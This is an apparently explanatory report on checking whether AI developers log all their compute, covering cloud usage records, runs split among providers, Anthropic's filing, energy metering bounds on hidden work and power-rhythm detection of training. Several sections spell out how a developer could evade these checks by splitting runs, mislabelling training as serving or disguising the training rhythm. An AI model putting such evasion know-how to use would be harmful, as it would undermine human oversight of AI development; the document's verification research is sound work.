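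Cloud companies can do much of this checking without reading a customer's code or data. They know which machines the customer requested and for how long, and they monitor network traffic and energy use to keep their equipment running. Some also collect readings from the chips. Heim and colleagues judged that this information was probably enough to recognise large-scale pre-training and inference and to estimate the number of operations. They did not think cloud companies could confirm what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without seeing the code or data. Special hardware might eventually let cloud companies confirm such facts while keeping the code and data secret.

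The basic information may be enough to start looking for an unlogged run, because a checker can ask about a missing job without knowing anything about its training data.

The proposal is weaker when the cloud company is also the AI developer, because the records would no longer come from an independent company. Heim and colleagues would still apply the same duties to a company's internal use of its own chips, which prevents an obvious exemption. They also listed how to recognize training reliably when someone tries to evade detection as an unsolved problem, and described their paper as a conceptual model rather than a finished policy.

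Heim and colleagues' plan for the United States has lost much of its legal basis. It built on Executive Order 14110, which called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule but not completed it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues had wanted cloud companies to do the same for American customers, which would have covered most of the leading developers. Without such a duty, an auditor needs either the developer's permission or a legal power to demand the records. A willing developer could authorise its cloud companies to send their usage records straight to the auditor.

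### Runs divided among providers or accounts

A developer might use several cloud companies for one training run because no single company has enough chips available. It might also divide a run so that no part reaches a reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this second practice "compute structuring", after the way some people split bank payments to avoid reports.

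Their method has three stages.

1. Cloud companies record each job's total operations, its speed and the traffic between its servers. A job that exceeds the limits on all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds any of them counts as possible training. The limit on total operations is well below the legal threshold, so that parts of a larger run can still count.
2. For each customer, the method adds together the flagged jobs that ran one after another. It also adds together flagged jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
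3. If the combined operations reach the legal threshold, or the combined speed would be high enough to train a frontier model in a few years, an inspector investigates.

If a customer used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each of three cloud companies, no single company would see a run above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, even though the combined total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶.

The method works only if someone can combine the cloud companies' records. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can support frontier training, and that these companies know who their customers are and share information about large jobs with each other or a central body. They acknowledge that companies now do this only partly, and that sharing records across the United States, Europe and China would be politically difficult. They also assume that a developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months. They aim to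 make undetected training so slow that the finished model would be out of date.

They conclude from working through scenarios that detection is probably feasible, but they have not tested the method on real jobs. Their best argument is that a developer can add misleading activity to a training job but can't remove the computation and communication that training needs. They also accept many false alarms, which seems reasonable when only a few companies can afford frontier training.

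The method could fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently and exchange very little data. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that reduced communication about 500-fold, but these used models with at most a billion parameters on four servers of eight chips each. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so they may not reflect what is possible now.

An alarm based on a customer's total would also be of limited use for a known frontier developer. The example's final run and other R&D took 99.36 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at an MFU of 40 per cent. If 75 per cent of those hours belonged to jobs large enough to count, the alarm could go off every quarter even if the developer's log were complete. The alarm is better suited to finding customers not known to be training large models.

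A check on total chip-hours is less vulnerable to a developer splitting a run among cloud companies, provided it covers all of them, because each company still bills for its part. The checker can find hours missing from the log without recognising that the parts belong to one run, but has to connect the parts to judge how large the run was.

### What Anthropic's IPO filing adds

People with no access to a developer can still find spending totals in public filings. Anthropic filed its registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, before its initial public offering. The statement listed $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026, almost four times the figure for the same period in 2025.

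The filing gives the cost of serving paying customers, $2.38 billion, but does not separate training from inference in the remainder. That large category includes pre-training, but also the inference used when the company's staff write code with Claude or when a model generates attempts during reinforcement learning. A delayed pre-training run might not change the category's total if other research used the chips instead.

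The filing also describes future commitments, but published totals differ widely.

| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|
| 29 September | at least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade, from a confidential prospectus that Reuters saw |
| 26 October | $542–567 billion | Commitments and reserved future capacity, as UA.News reports them |
| After 26 October | $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware's total for the deals Anthropic named |
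| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the amended filing |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in a later amendment |

Anthropic left its own total blank in the October filing. The Tom's Hardware figure combines minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates, so it isn't a firm debt. The company's November 2 figure excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed dollar amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

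Most of this money is for chips that will enter service years from now, so a checker can't use the commitments to work out the company's capacity in a past quarter. They can help the checker judge whether a later list of chips is plausible. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, about four times Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute in the first half of 2026. The checker would want an explanation if the company's list of chips barely grew over that year.

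The SEC does not vouch for these figures. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy. Companies can also usually include unaudited interim figures, so a checker needs to find out which periods the auditor examined.

### How financial auditors look for missing items

Auditors have long looked for bills that a company left out of its accounts. In one common test, they trace each payment made in the weeks after the accounting period ended to an invoice and find out when the supplier provided the service. If a company paid in July for chips it used in June, the cost belongs in June's accounts. Auditors may also ask suppliers what the company owes them, including suppliers with a small or zero balance in the accounts, because an unrecorded invoice can explain the low balance. Contracts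 and board minutes can reveal suppliers that do not appear in the accounts.

A compute checker can use the same tests. At $3 an hour, the short-term chips in the example would have cost about $6.5 million. If the developer paid for them after the quarter ended, the checker would trace the payment to the invoice and then to the missing 2.16 million chip-hours. A financial auditor would stop once the cost was recorded in the right period, but the compute checker would also look for those hours in the log.

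Suppliers' public filings can help find contracts too. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series by capefearadvisors, traced some of Anthropic's computing arrangements through other companies' filings. A TeraWulf filing, for example, records a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. But a checker who relied on filings alone would have missed a deal with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, that appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

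Financial auditors look only for material errors, meaning those that a reasonable investor would be likely to consider important. For a company without steady profits, auditors often start with a threshold of about 0.5 to 1 per cent of revenue, then consider whether smaller errors might matter for other reasons. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so 0.5 per cent would be $166 million. This is an illustration, not the figure Anthropic's auditor used.

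At $3 an hour, $166 million would buy about 55 million chip-hours, more than two and a half times as many as the flagship run in the example. Anthropic tells investors that a training run can cost "many millions of dollars", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A run could therefore be very large by the standards of AI regulation and still cost too little to matter much in the company's accounts.

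A stricter financial audit would not solve this problem, because a developer can leave a run out of the log without making an accounting error. If it pays for the chips and records the cost as R&D in the right quarter, its accounts can be correct. The auditor has no reason to check whether the money went to one large training run or thousands of experiments, since both count as R&D. To check the list of runs, someone would have to audit the log itself, with access to the cloud companies' usage records and the developer's scheduler.

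## Comparing the log with metered energy

Accelerators that a developer owns produce no rental invoices, but they use electricity whenever they run. A meter on the supply line can measure this without relying on the developer's software. The checker estimates how much energy the logged work should have used and compares the estimate with the meter reading. If the reading is much higher, the accelerators may have done work that isn't in the log.

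To compare the log with metered energy, the checker has to find out how much energy reached the chips, which mostly requires putting good meters in the right places. The checker also has to work out how much computation that energy could have supported, which is much harder.

### From the utility meter to the chips

Electricity enters a data centre through the utility's meter. Transformers lower its voltage, and it usually passes through equipment with batteries that keep the servers running during a power cut. The transformers and the battery equipment both lose some of it as heat. Pumps, fans and chillers use more of it to cool the building. The rest reaches the racks, where power supplies convert it to the low voltage that servers use and lose a little more. Inside each server, the accelerators share the power with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans.

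A checker who starts from the utility meter therefore has to calculate:

**energy reaching the servers = grid supply + on-site generation − energy sent back to the grid − energy added to batteries − cooling, conversion losses and other building use**

Each power source needs its own meter. A site with gas turbines, for example, can run chips on electricity that doesn't appear on its utility bill. The checker would need a meter on each generator and could compare its readings with fuel deliveries.

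Cooling and conversion losses can be large enough to make the utility bill almost useless for finding an unlogged run. The developer in the quarterly ledger has 100,000 H100s. At 1,450 watts each, including their share of the servers and network, they would use about 313 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 90 days. With Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.1 to 1.7, the utility meter could read anywhere from 345 to 532 GWh. The ledger's 15.12 million unexplained chip-hours would use only about 22 GWh at the same power. No assumed ratio would be accurate enough to find them, so the checker needs a meter between the cooling equipment and the racks.

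Even perfect readings for every chip would understate the energy the servers use. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues, 2025) compared readings from an external meter with those from the built-in sensors of a server with four H100s. When idle, the server drew 783 watts more than the sensors reported, and in a stress test the gap rose to 941 watts. That increase of 158 watts is nearly a quarter of what one H100 draws at full power, so a checker can't correct for the missing power by adding a fixed amount per server.

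Software that estimates a server's total energy use has the same problem. A popular tool, Code Carbon, was wrong by up to 10.3 per cent in these tests. Calibrating it on the server reduced the largest error to 8.9 per cent, or 6.6 per cent when the researchers also estimated the load in advance.

### How accurate the readings are

The meters that utilities install for large customers usually belong to accuracy classes that allow an error of 0.2 or 0.5 per cent. Makers of rack meters commonly claim an error of about 1 per cent. These specifications apply to meters in good condition, and the sensors that feed a large meter add their own errors.

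The chips' own power readings are less accurate. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia chips from 12 generations and compared about 20 of them with an external meter. Nvidia's documentation gave an accuracy of plus or minus 5 watts, but they found that the error grew with the power drawn and was usually within 5 per cent. For an H100 drawing 700 watts, a 5 per cent error is 35 watts.

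The error was stable for each chip but differed between chips, even those of the same model, so a checker could calibrate a chip once and correct its later readings. Across thousands of chips, some errors would probably cancel out, although Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed.

The sensors also miss some of the power a chip draws. Nvidia chips provide a new reading only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an external measuring device. On the A100, each reading averages only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, so the sensor does not measure power for three-quarters of the chip's running time. One reading option on the H100 works the same way, while the default gives an average over a full second.

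This matters most for short programs. When Yang and colleagues ran nine of them once each and used the reported figures, the energy error averaged 39 per cent. When they repeated each program many times, varied the timing and discarded the first readings, the error fell to about 5 per cent. In a training run that lasts weeks, the sensor has far more chances to measure every phase of the work.

Kocher and colleagues saw a similar improvement over longer periods. For single passes through the training data, readings from Nvidia's command-line tool correlated with the external meter at only 0.64, largely because the tool often returned too few samples. For whole training runs, the correlation was 0.99. But a high correlation doesn't show that the readings are accurate, since a sensor that always read 5 per cent low would correlate perfectly.

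| Where the reading comes from | What it covers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | Everything the site takes from the grid | 0.2 or 0.5%, by specification |
| Rack meter | Servers and network equipment in the rack | About 1%, by specification |
| Laboratory meter used by Kocher and colleagues | One server | 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range |
| On-chip sensor, tested by Yang and colleagues | One accelerator | Usually within 5% |

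A power reading can also cover more hardware than its label indicates. Yang and colleagues found that on Nvidia's GH200, which combines an ordinary processor with an accelerator, one reading described as the accelerator's power included the processor's as well.

For the example developer, a 1 per cent error in measuring the energy reaching the servers would be about 3 GWh, enough to run 1,000 H100s and their share of the servers for the whole quarter. Random noise in the readings would mostly average out over 90 days, but a badly calibrated meter would be wrong in the same direction every hour. The checker should therefore choose who calibrates the meters and seal the meters afterwards.

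### Why a joule does not buy a fixed amount of computation

A watt is one joule per second. A single operation on an AI chip usually takes a few picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule, but the amount varies too much for a checker to calculate the number of operations by dividing the metered energy by a fixed figure such as 2 pJ.

Much of a chip's energy goes into switching its transistors on and off. The energy an operation uses depends on how many transistors switch and at what voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the main influences on energy use in an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100. They multiplied matrices of the same size using 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use.

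| What changes | Highest cost per operation divided by lowest |
|---|---:|
| Number format | 13.5 |
| Data values | 1.88 |
| Whether the data stay in memory on the chip | 1.04 |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (estimated) |

Number format matters most because a 32-bit number has more digits to process than an 8-bit one. Data values matter because a transistor that already holds the right value doesn't need to switch, so multiplying matrices full of zeros uses little power. An earlier study, *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022), found that an A100's power differed by up to 67 per cent when only the values in the matrices changed.

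The effect of memory was small because this type of calculation uses each number many times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues expect the effect to be much larger for work that mostly moves data.

They could not control the chip's clock speed, so they estimated the effect of voltage. A faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. If the voltage can vary by 10 per cent either way, an operation at the highest voltage uses (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5, times as much energy as one at the lowest.

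The lowest energy use across all 60 combinations was 0.786 pJ per operation and the highest was 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much. A chip also draws power when it isn't calculating. The same A100 drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts while idle, depending partly on what it had been doing just before.

In real training, power can be only loosely linked to useful work. For *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) carried out almost 3,000 training runs on six types of chip. On an A100, increasing the batch size (the number of examples the model processes together) from 1 to 128 raised average MFU from 0.4 to 28.1 per cent, but raised power only from 189 to 307 watts. Each useful operation therefore took about 40 times as much energy at a batch size of 1 as at 128.

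The amount of inference can be even harder to judge from power draw. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) reports that an A100 serving a 32-billion-parameter model drew about 350 watts when it handled one request at a time and about 400 watts when it could handle up to 256. H100s approach their 700-watt limit even at moderate utilization, according to *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025). A chip at its limit can do more work without drawing more power if the work becomes more efficient.

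The checker can predict power more accurately for logged work because the log should record what kind of work it was. Enskat and Wiesner predicted power from MFU with an average error of around 10 per cent when they used one formula for each type of chip. The error fell to around 1 per cent when they used a separate formula for each combination of chip, number format and batch size.

The ledger lists 99.36 million chip-hours of R&D. If every error went the same way, a 10 per cent error in the expected energy would correspond to almost 10 million chip-hours, and a 1 per cent error to about 1 million. The 1 per cent figure is probably optimistic for a large cluster. Enskat and Wiesner tested one chip at a time, so their runs did not include the power used for communication between chips, and they measured the error on the same data they had used to fit the formulas.

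Power readings are also too coarse to show why a chip ran out of work, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a technical account of training software.

For unlogged work, the checker has none of the details that made the better predictions possible, so surplus energy could come from a small amount of energy-intensive computation or a large amount of energy-efficient computation.

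### The largest computation a power total could hide

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much low-energy computation the checker would have to allow for. Their result, β (beta), is the largest amount of unlogged computation, as a fraction of the chip's capacity, that a power total cannot rule out.

They assume, in the checker's favour, that the meter is trustworthy and that the logged work really ran. The second assumption leaves out an important case. If an unlogged run replaced a logged one, the total energy might still look right, and the checker would need other evidence, such as re-execution, to rule out the substitution.

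The calculation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---:|
| T | Length of the period | Any |
| F | Peak speed in the logged work's number format | 312 trillion operations per second |
| D | Number of logged operations | Depends on the log |
| h | Share of capacity used by logged work, D ÷ (F × T) | 0 to 1 |
| r₁ | Lowest energy per logged operation | 1.10 pJ |
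| r₂ | Highest energy per logged operation | 2.19 pJ |
| X | Number of hidden operations | Unknown |
| c | Lowest extra energy per hidden operation | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔP | Width of the range for overhead power | 41.2 watts |
| γ | Peak speed in the hidden work's format, divided by F | 2 |

The values of r₁ and r₂ are for 16-bit numbers, the format of the logged work in this example. The hidden work uses 8-bit integers, for which the A100's peak speed is twice as high, so γ is 2.

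To find c, Kimpson and colleagues added increasing amounts of 8-bit work to a fixed 10-second test and measured how much the energy rose. Their best estimate was 0.53 pJ per operation, but they used the lower end of its statistical range. For overhead, they took the idle readings of 62.9 to 96.2 watts and widened the range by 5 per cent at each end to allow for measurement error, which gives 59.8 to 101.0 watts.

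The first limit on hidden work is energy. The checker sees only the total, and honest work could have used as much as r₂ × D plus the highest overhead. A total below that is no proof of anything wrong. But the logged work might really have used only r₁ × D plus the lowest overhead, and hidden work could account for the difference:

c × X ≤ (r₂ − r₁) × D + ΔP × T

Dividing both sides by c and by the chip's capacity, F × T, gives the hidden work as a share of capacity:

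**energy limit = h × (r₂ − r₁) ÷ c + ΔP ÷ (c × F)**

The second limit is time. Even at peak speed, the logged work needs a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. Because the hidden work can run γ times as fast:

**time limit = (1 − h) × γ**

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is whichever is smaller. With the A100's values, the first part of the energy limit is (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or 2.14 for each unit of h. The overhead part is:

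41.2 ÷ [(0.51 × 10⁻¹²) × (3.12 × 10¹⁴)] ≈ 0.26

The energy limit is therefore 2.14h + 0.26, and the time limit is 2 − 2h. More logged work raises the energy limit, because the checker is unsure how much energy each logged operation uses, but it leaves less time for hidden work.

| Share of capacity used by logged work (h) | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
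| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | **1.16** |
| 0.70 | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The worst case is where the two limits meet:

2.14h + 0.26 = 2 − 2h

h = 1.74 ÷ 4.14 ≈ 0.42

β = 2 × (1 − 0.42) = **1.16**

In one hour, an A100 could perform about 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations at its 16-bit peak. If the log accounted for 4.7 × 10¹⁷ of them, the metered energy would not rule out another 1.3 × 10¹⁸ hidden 8-bit operations. That is more than the chip's 16-bit peak for the hour because 8-bit operations run faster.

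Kimpson and colleagues also showed that a developer could hide work equal to 0.41 of an A100's capacity from this check, so the true worst case for their setup lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The upper figure overstates the room for hidden work because it assumes that the logged work could run at the chip's published peak speed and leave the rest of the hour free. A real training run with an MFU of 40 per cent may occupy the chip for the full hour. The bound fell to 0.91 when the researchers used the speeds they had measured. They also doubt that anyone could train a frontier model from scratch with 8-bit integers, and if the hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers, the bound would be 0.66. Both bounds are still far too large for a useful check on an unlogged run.

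### What the checker must know to reduce the bound

More information about the logged work, or stronger assumptions about the hidden work, would make the meter more useful. Kimpson and colleagues add these one at a time, and each row of the table also includes those from the rows above it.

| What the checker knows or assumes | Change in the calculation | β |
|---|---|---:|
| The meter is trustworthy, and the logged work ran in the stated number format | None | 1.16 |
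| The energy cost of the logged work, from re-execution at the same clock speed | r₂ − r₁ falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much as the transformer work the researchers measured | c rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip had work loaded throughout, so it never reached its lowest idle power | ΔP falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

In the second row, measuring the energy used in re-execution would remove most of the doubt about data values, but not all of it, because two chips can use slightly different amounts of energy for the same work. The researchers allowed 0.05 pJ per operation for that difference. They found a spread of only 2 to 3 per cent between A100s, but they did not test different types of chip. For a checker using another manufacturer's chips, they suggest allowing 0.2 pJ, which would raise β from 0.34 to about 0.54.

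Re-execution helps only if the checker also knows the clock speed of the original run. Otherwise, the two runs might have used different voltages without the checker knowing. The energy measured in the re-run could then be wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and β would stay at around 1.

No checker can observe the clock reliably today. In principle, the chip could report its clock speed with a signature that proves the report is genuine, or the data centre could fix the speed by policy. An antenna beside the rack might also pick up the clock from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Kimpson and colleagues judge that none of these methods is ready to deploy, so the figures of 0.34 and below describe a check that nobody can yet carry out. The paper gives no separate value of β for clock observation.

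The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about work the checker can't see. The 0.51 pJ figure came from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. The researchers then measured one layer of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, processing real text with most of its arithmetic in 8-bit integers. Each added operation took 2.54 pJ in one version of this test and 3.21 pJ in the other. The researchers used 2.53 pJ, the lower end of the statistical range for the version that used less energy.

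It is reasonable to expect useful work to use more energy than multiplying zeros, but two versions of one layer can't establish the minimum for all useful work. A more efficient calculation would allow a larger hidden run. Because the assumption about useful work reduces the bound by almost four-fifths, I would not treat 0.071 as a measured limit.

The last reduction, to 0.059, comes from the safer assumption that a chip that has been working throughout the period can't have the low idle power of one that has just been switched on. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about overhead. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that β could fall to 0.030 if a trusted device measured the overhead directly.

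Even 0.059 is not negligible. Over a 90-day quarter, it would equal the operations that one A100 could perform at peak speed in about five days.

### Why these figures do not apply to a whole data centre

Multiplying 0.059 by the capacity of a large cluster does not give the largest possible unlogged run. Kimpson and colleagues derived the bound for one device and have no version for many devices that share power and cooling. Each chip has its own limit on free time, and the total for a cluster would depend on how the developer divided the logged work among the chips. One chip might be full while another was almost free, even if the average across the cluster was the same.

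The values also come from a single GPU model, the A100, with one driver version and in one computing cluster. The formula could still apply to an H100 or a Blackwell chip, but the values would need to be measured again and might be quite different.

Some of the simplifications make the bound too high. The researchers assume that the logged work, the hidden work and the overhead all use the least energy at the same time, but they don't show that one chip could achieve this. Other simplifications could make the bound too low. The chip's clock barely changed during the main tests, so the range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ doesn't include the full effect of voltage. The researchers also used the chip's own energy counter, for which Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure. A separate meter on the power feed would have its own calibration error and would include some conversion and cooling losses, which would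 widen the range for overhead.

The bound uses only the total energy, not patterns in power over time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses those patterns to look for the regular rhythm of training.

### What a meter can confirm

A meter is much more useful for checking a claim that equipment was switched off. The checker doesn't need to know how much energy an operation uses, because a server without power performs none. The idle server that Kocher and colleagues tested drew at least 783 watts, so even a rack meter with an error of several per cent could show whether it was on.

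Racks often have two power feeds, and the checker needs a meter on both. An inspection or a seal should also confirm that the machines are still in the rack, because an empty rack will give a zero reading even if its machines are running elsewhere.

Metered energy is weaker evidence for a developer's claim that a chip was idle if the chip was left on. In the calculation for the A100, β is 0.26 when there is no logged work, because the checker is unsure how much of the power is overhead. To show that a group of chips did no training, it is therefore better to switch them off than to leave them waiting for work.

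Rack meters could still help check the 2.16 million idle chip-hours in the quarterly ledger that lack counter readings, by showing whether the machines involved ran near full power for long periods. If they did, the developer's explanation would be wrong. If the racks drew only their usual idle power, the checker could rule out sustained heavy use, but not every small job.

A meter can also reveal chips missing from the developer's list. Suppose a site lists 10,000 H100s, which should draw no more than about 14.5 megawatts with their servers and network equipment. If the meter on the supply to the racks shows 20 megawatts, something else is drawing the other 5.5 megawatts, which is enough for about 3,800 more H100s. Other equipment might be using that power, so the checker would have to inspect the site. But a reading within the expected 14.5 megawatts wouldn't prove that the list was complete,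 because unlisted chips could be running while some of the listed ones were idle.

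## Checking that logged work is labelled correctly

Every total in the quarter's ledger can match the outside evidence even if one of the ledger's labels is false. If the developer trained a model on 4,000 chips for the whole quarter but logged the work as customer inference, the ledger's 54 million chip-hours of inference would include 8.64 million chip-hours of training. At an MFU of 40 per cent, this training would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and 40 per cent of the flagship run's computation.

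Mislabelling training as serving would not change the chip list, the scheduler's job assignments, the cloud company's bills or the 7 per cent residual. It would hardly change the energy total either. If training drew 10 per cent more power than serving, the mislabelled work would add about 1.25 GWh to a quarterly total of roughly 313 GWh. This 0.4 per cent increase is smaller than the error of an ordinary rack meter.

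The false label changes the reported shares. The developer would report that R&D took 46 per cent of its compute instead of the true 50, and that customers got 25 per cent instead of 21. Under a rule that sets minimum or maximum shares, a four-point difference could determine whether the developer had complied.

Work can be mislabelled without anyone planning to deceive. Dean and Larsen worry that once a company has a target to meet, its staff will gradually describe more of their work in whatever way helps meet it. They also expect mandatory reporting to help, because a chief executive and board who could face penalties for a false statement would want to check the labels themselves.

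Training logged as idle time is the easiest false label to detect, because a working chip draws far more power than an idle one. Training logged as serving is harder to detect, because training and serving both keep the chips busy. If a developer logs capabilities research as safety research, the entry may be accurate about the computation and wrong only about its purpose.

### Why reinforcement learning looks like serving

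In pre-training, thousands of chips repeat nearly the same step for weeks and wait for one another at the end of each repetition. Serving follows customer demand, and small groups of chips can answer requests independently. A checker with good sensors has a reasonable chance of telling the two apart.

Reinforcement learning combines both kinds of work, because the model has to write its attempts, called rollouts, before it can learn from them. The developer regularly copies the updated weights to the chips that generate the rollouts, and those chips can use the same software as the ones that serve customers.

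Generating answers took 93 per cent of the chip-hours in the earlier example, where a model wrote 100 answers for every ten it learned from. If the 8.64 million mislabelled chip-hours were used for the same kind of reinforcement learning, about 8 million went on generating text and 0.6 million on adjusting weights. A sensor that detected every weight update would therefore still miss most of the work.

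Mislabelling was a smaller problem when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training then made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Google DeepMind staff helped write. Developers now also use significant compute to generate training data and to teach models to reason. The United Nations lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things verifiers can check now or soon. That seems fair for pre-training but optimistic for reinforcement learning.

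Dean and Larsen classify rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. They divide this category by whether the inference advances capabilities. Under their scheme, a checker who confirmed that a chip was doing inference would still have to find out who the text was for and what they did with it.

The correct label for a job can change after the developer logs it. For example, a conversation with a customer in May is ordinary serving, but the developer may add it to a training set in August. Dean and Larsen would then count the conversation as feeding into training, even if the developer paraphrased it first. A checker should therefore also start from the training sets and trace a sample of their contents back to the jobs that produced them.

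AI Futures Project suggests a stricter rule that would avoid some of this work. Its best guess is that developers should agree not to pay outside companies to generate and grade training data, and not to train on records of their own customers' conversations. Any customer text in a training set would then be a breach, which is easier to check than thousands of individual labels, but developers would lose a useful source of data.

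### Looking for the rhythm of training in a site's power

Chips that train one model together draw high power while they calculate, then less while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. Text generation has no fixed rhythm like this, because serving software adds and removes requests at every step.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published in October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter on a data centre's supply could detect the rhythm. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated the power readings. For training, they used a model from earlier research on the electricity grid, in which power falls by about 30 per cent during each exchange. They wrote their own model of inference and have not checked it against real readings. Each simulated site had one main workload, either training or inference, that accounted for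 90 per cent of peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts, because one hot chip or congested link slows all the chips. A test that looks for a single frequency can miss it, so the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks the rhythm as its frequency changes.

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
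2. In each frame, measure how far each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second stands above the typical level.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for jumping between them.
4. Raise an alarm if the path scores higher than 99 per cent of the paths from simulated sites whose main workload is inference.

The score for a path is:

V = (1 ÷ N) × (Σ Lⱼ − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|)

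where N is the number of frames, Lⱼ the strength of the chosen frequency in frame j, on a logarithmic scale, kⱼ that frequency's position in the list, and λ the penalty for moving one position. A steady or slowly drifting rhythm gets a high score because it is strong in every frame and needs few jumps.

When the simulated operator did not try to hide its training runs, the method detected at least 96 per cent of them at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. When the rhythm drifted moderately, the method detected all of them, while the better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 23 per cent.

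The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. It fell to 32 per cent when each reading averaged a full second, because the high and low parts of the cycle largely cancelled out. Billing meters usually record energy over many minutes, so the checker would need a separate instrument.

The researchers also simulated an operator that knew the method and tried to disguise the rhythm. They tested eight strategies at different strengths, making 46 combinations. In 43 of these, the method still detected at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows. Only very irregular training steps hid most of the windows, up to 73 per cent in the strongest version.

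But a day contains 288 such windows, and the checker can combine them. Even a well-disguised run usually triggers the detector more often than chance would. Over a simulated day, the combined test caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used the strongest disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run. Watching for longer would not have helped this test catch most of the runs it missed, because the evidence against them did not grow on average.

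Irregular steps also make training less efficient. In small tests with a 30-million-parameter language model, the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. The strongest disguise required the least extra compute. The one that required the most hid only 55 per cent of windows, and the combined test caught every such run within six hours.

If mislabelled work needed 93 per cent more chip-hours than ordinary work, the 8.64 million mislabelled chip-hours would achieve only as much as about 4.5 million ordinary ones. That would be a substantial deterrent, but it is unclear whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model.

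The method is harder to use at a site where the developer is also allowed to train. The developer in the example logs a flagship run and many experiments, so a meter on the whole site would detect permitted training every day. The checker would need separate meters on the racks logged as serving. Even there, some honest work, such as processing a large batch of documents, has a regular cycle. On an A100, the chip's own power controller produced a rhythm within the range the method searches.

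Batteries, which a site may have to help the grid, can also smooth out the rhythm in power use before it reaches the meter. A meter between the batteries and the chips would avoid that problem. The simulation did not cover the text-generation stage of reinforcement learning, which would probably look more like serving than training.

### Recording the current into a real chip

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, placed a coil around one of an Nvidia H200 chip's power cables to measure the current. The recordings total 23.4 hours, at about 200,000 readings a second. The chip spent that time training and serving a language model with 168 million parameters, running other programs, and sitting idle.

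Most earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training. They worked well on ordinary training, but in one study detection fell to 43 per cent when training was disguised in a way the detector had not seen. Kimpson's detector learned only from the operator's declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, and it flags anything sufficiently different. Hidden training has to resemble the declared work to escape it, which is harder than not looking like training.

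The detector divides the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 measurements of how the current varies. An algorithm called an isolation forest then repeatedly divides the windows at random and gives a high score to any window that it can quickly separate from the rest. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using a second set of recordings of declared work. The detector raises an alarm only when it flags three out of five consecutive windows.

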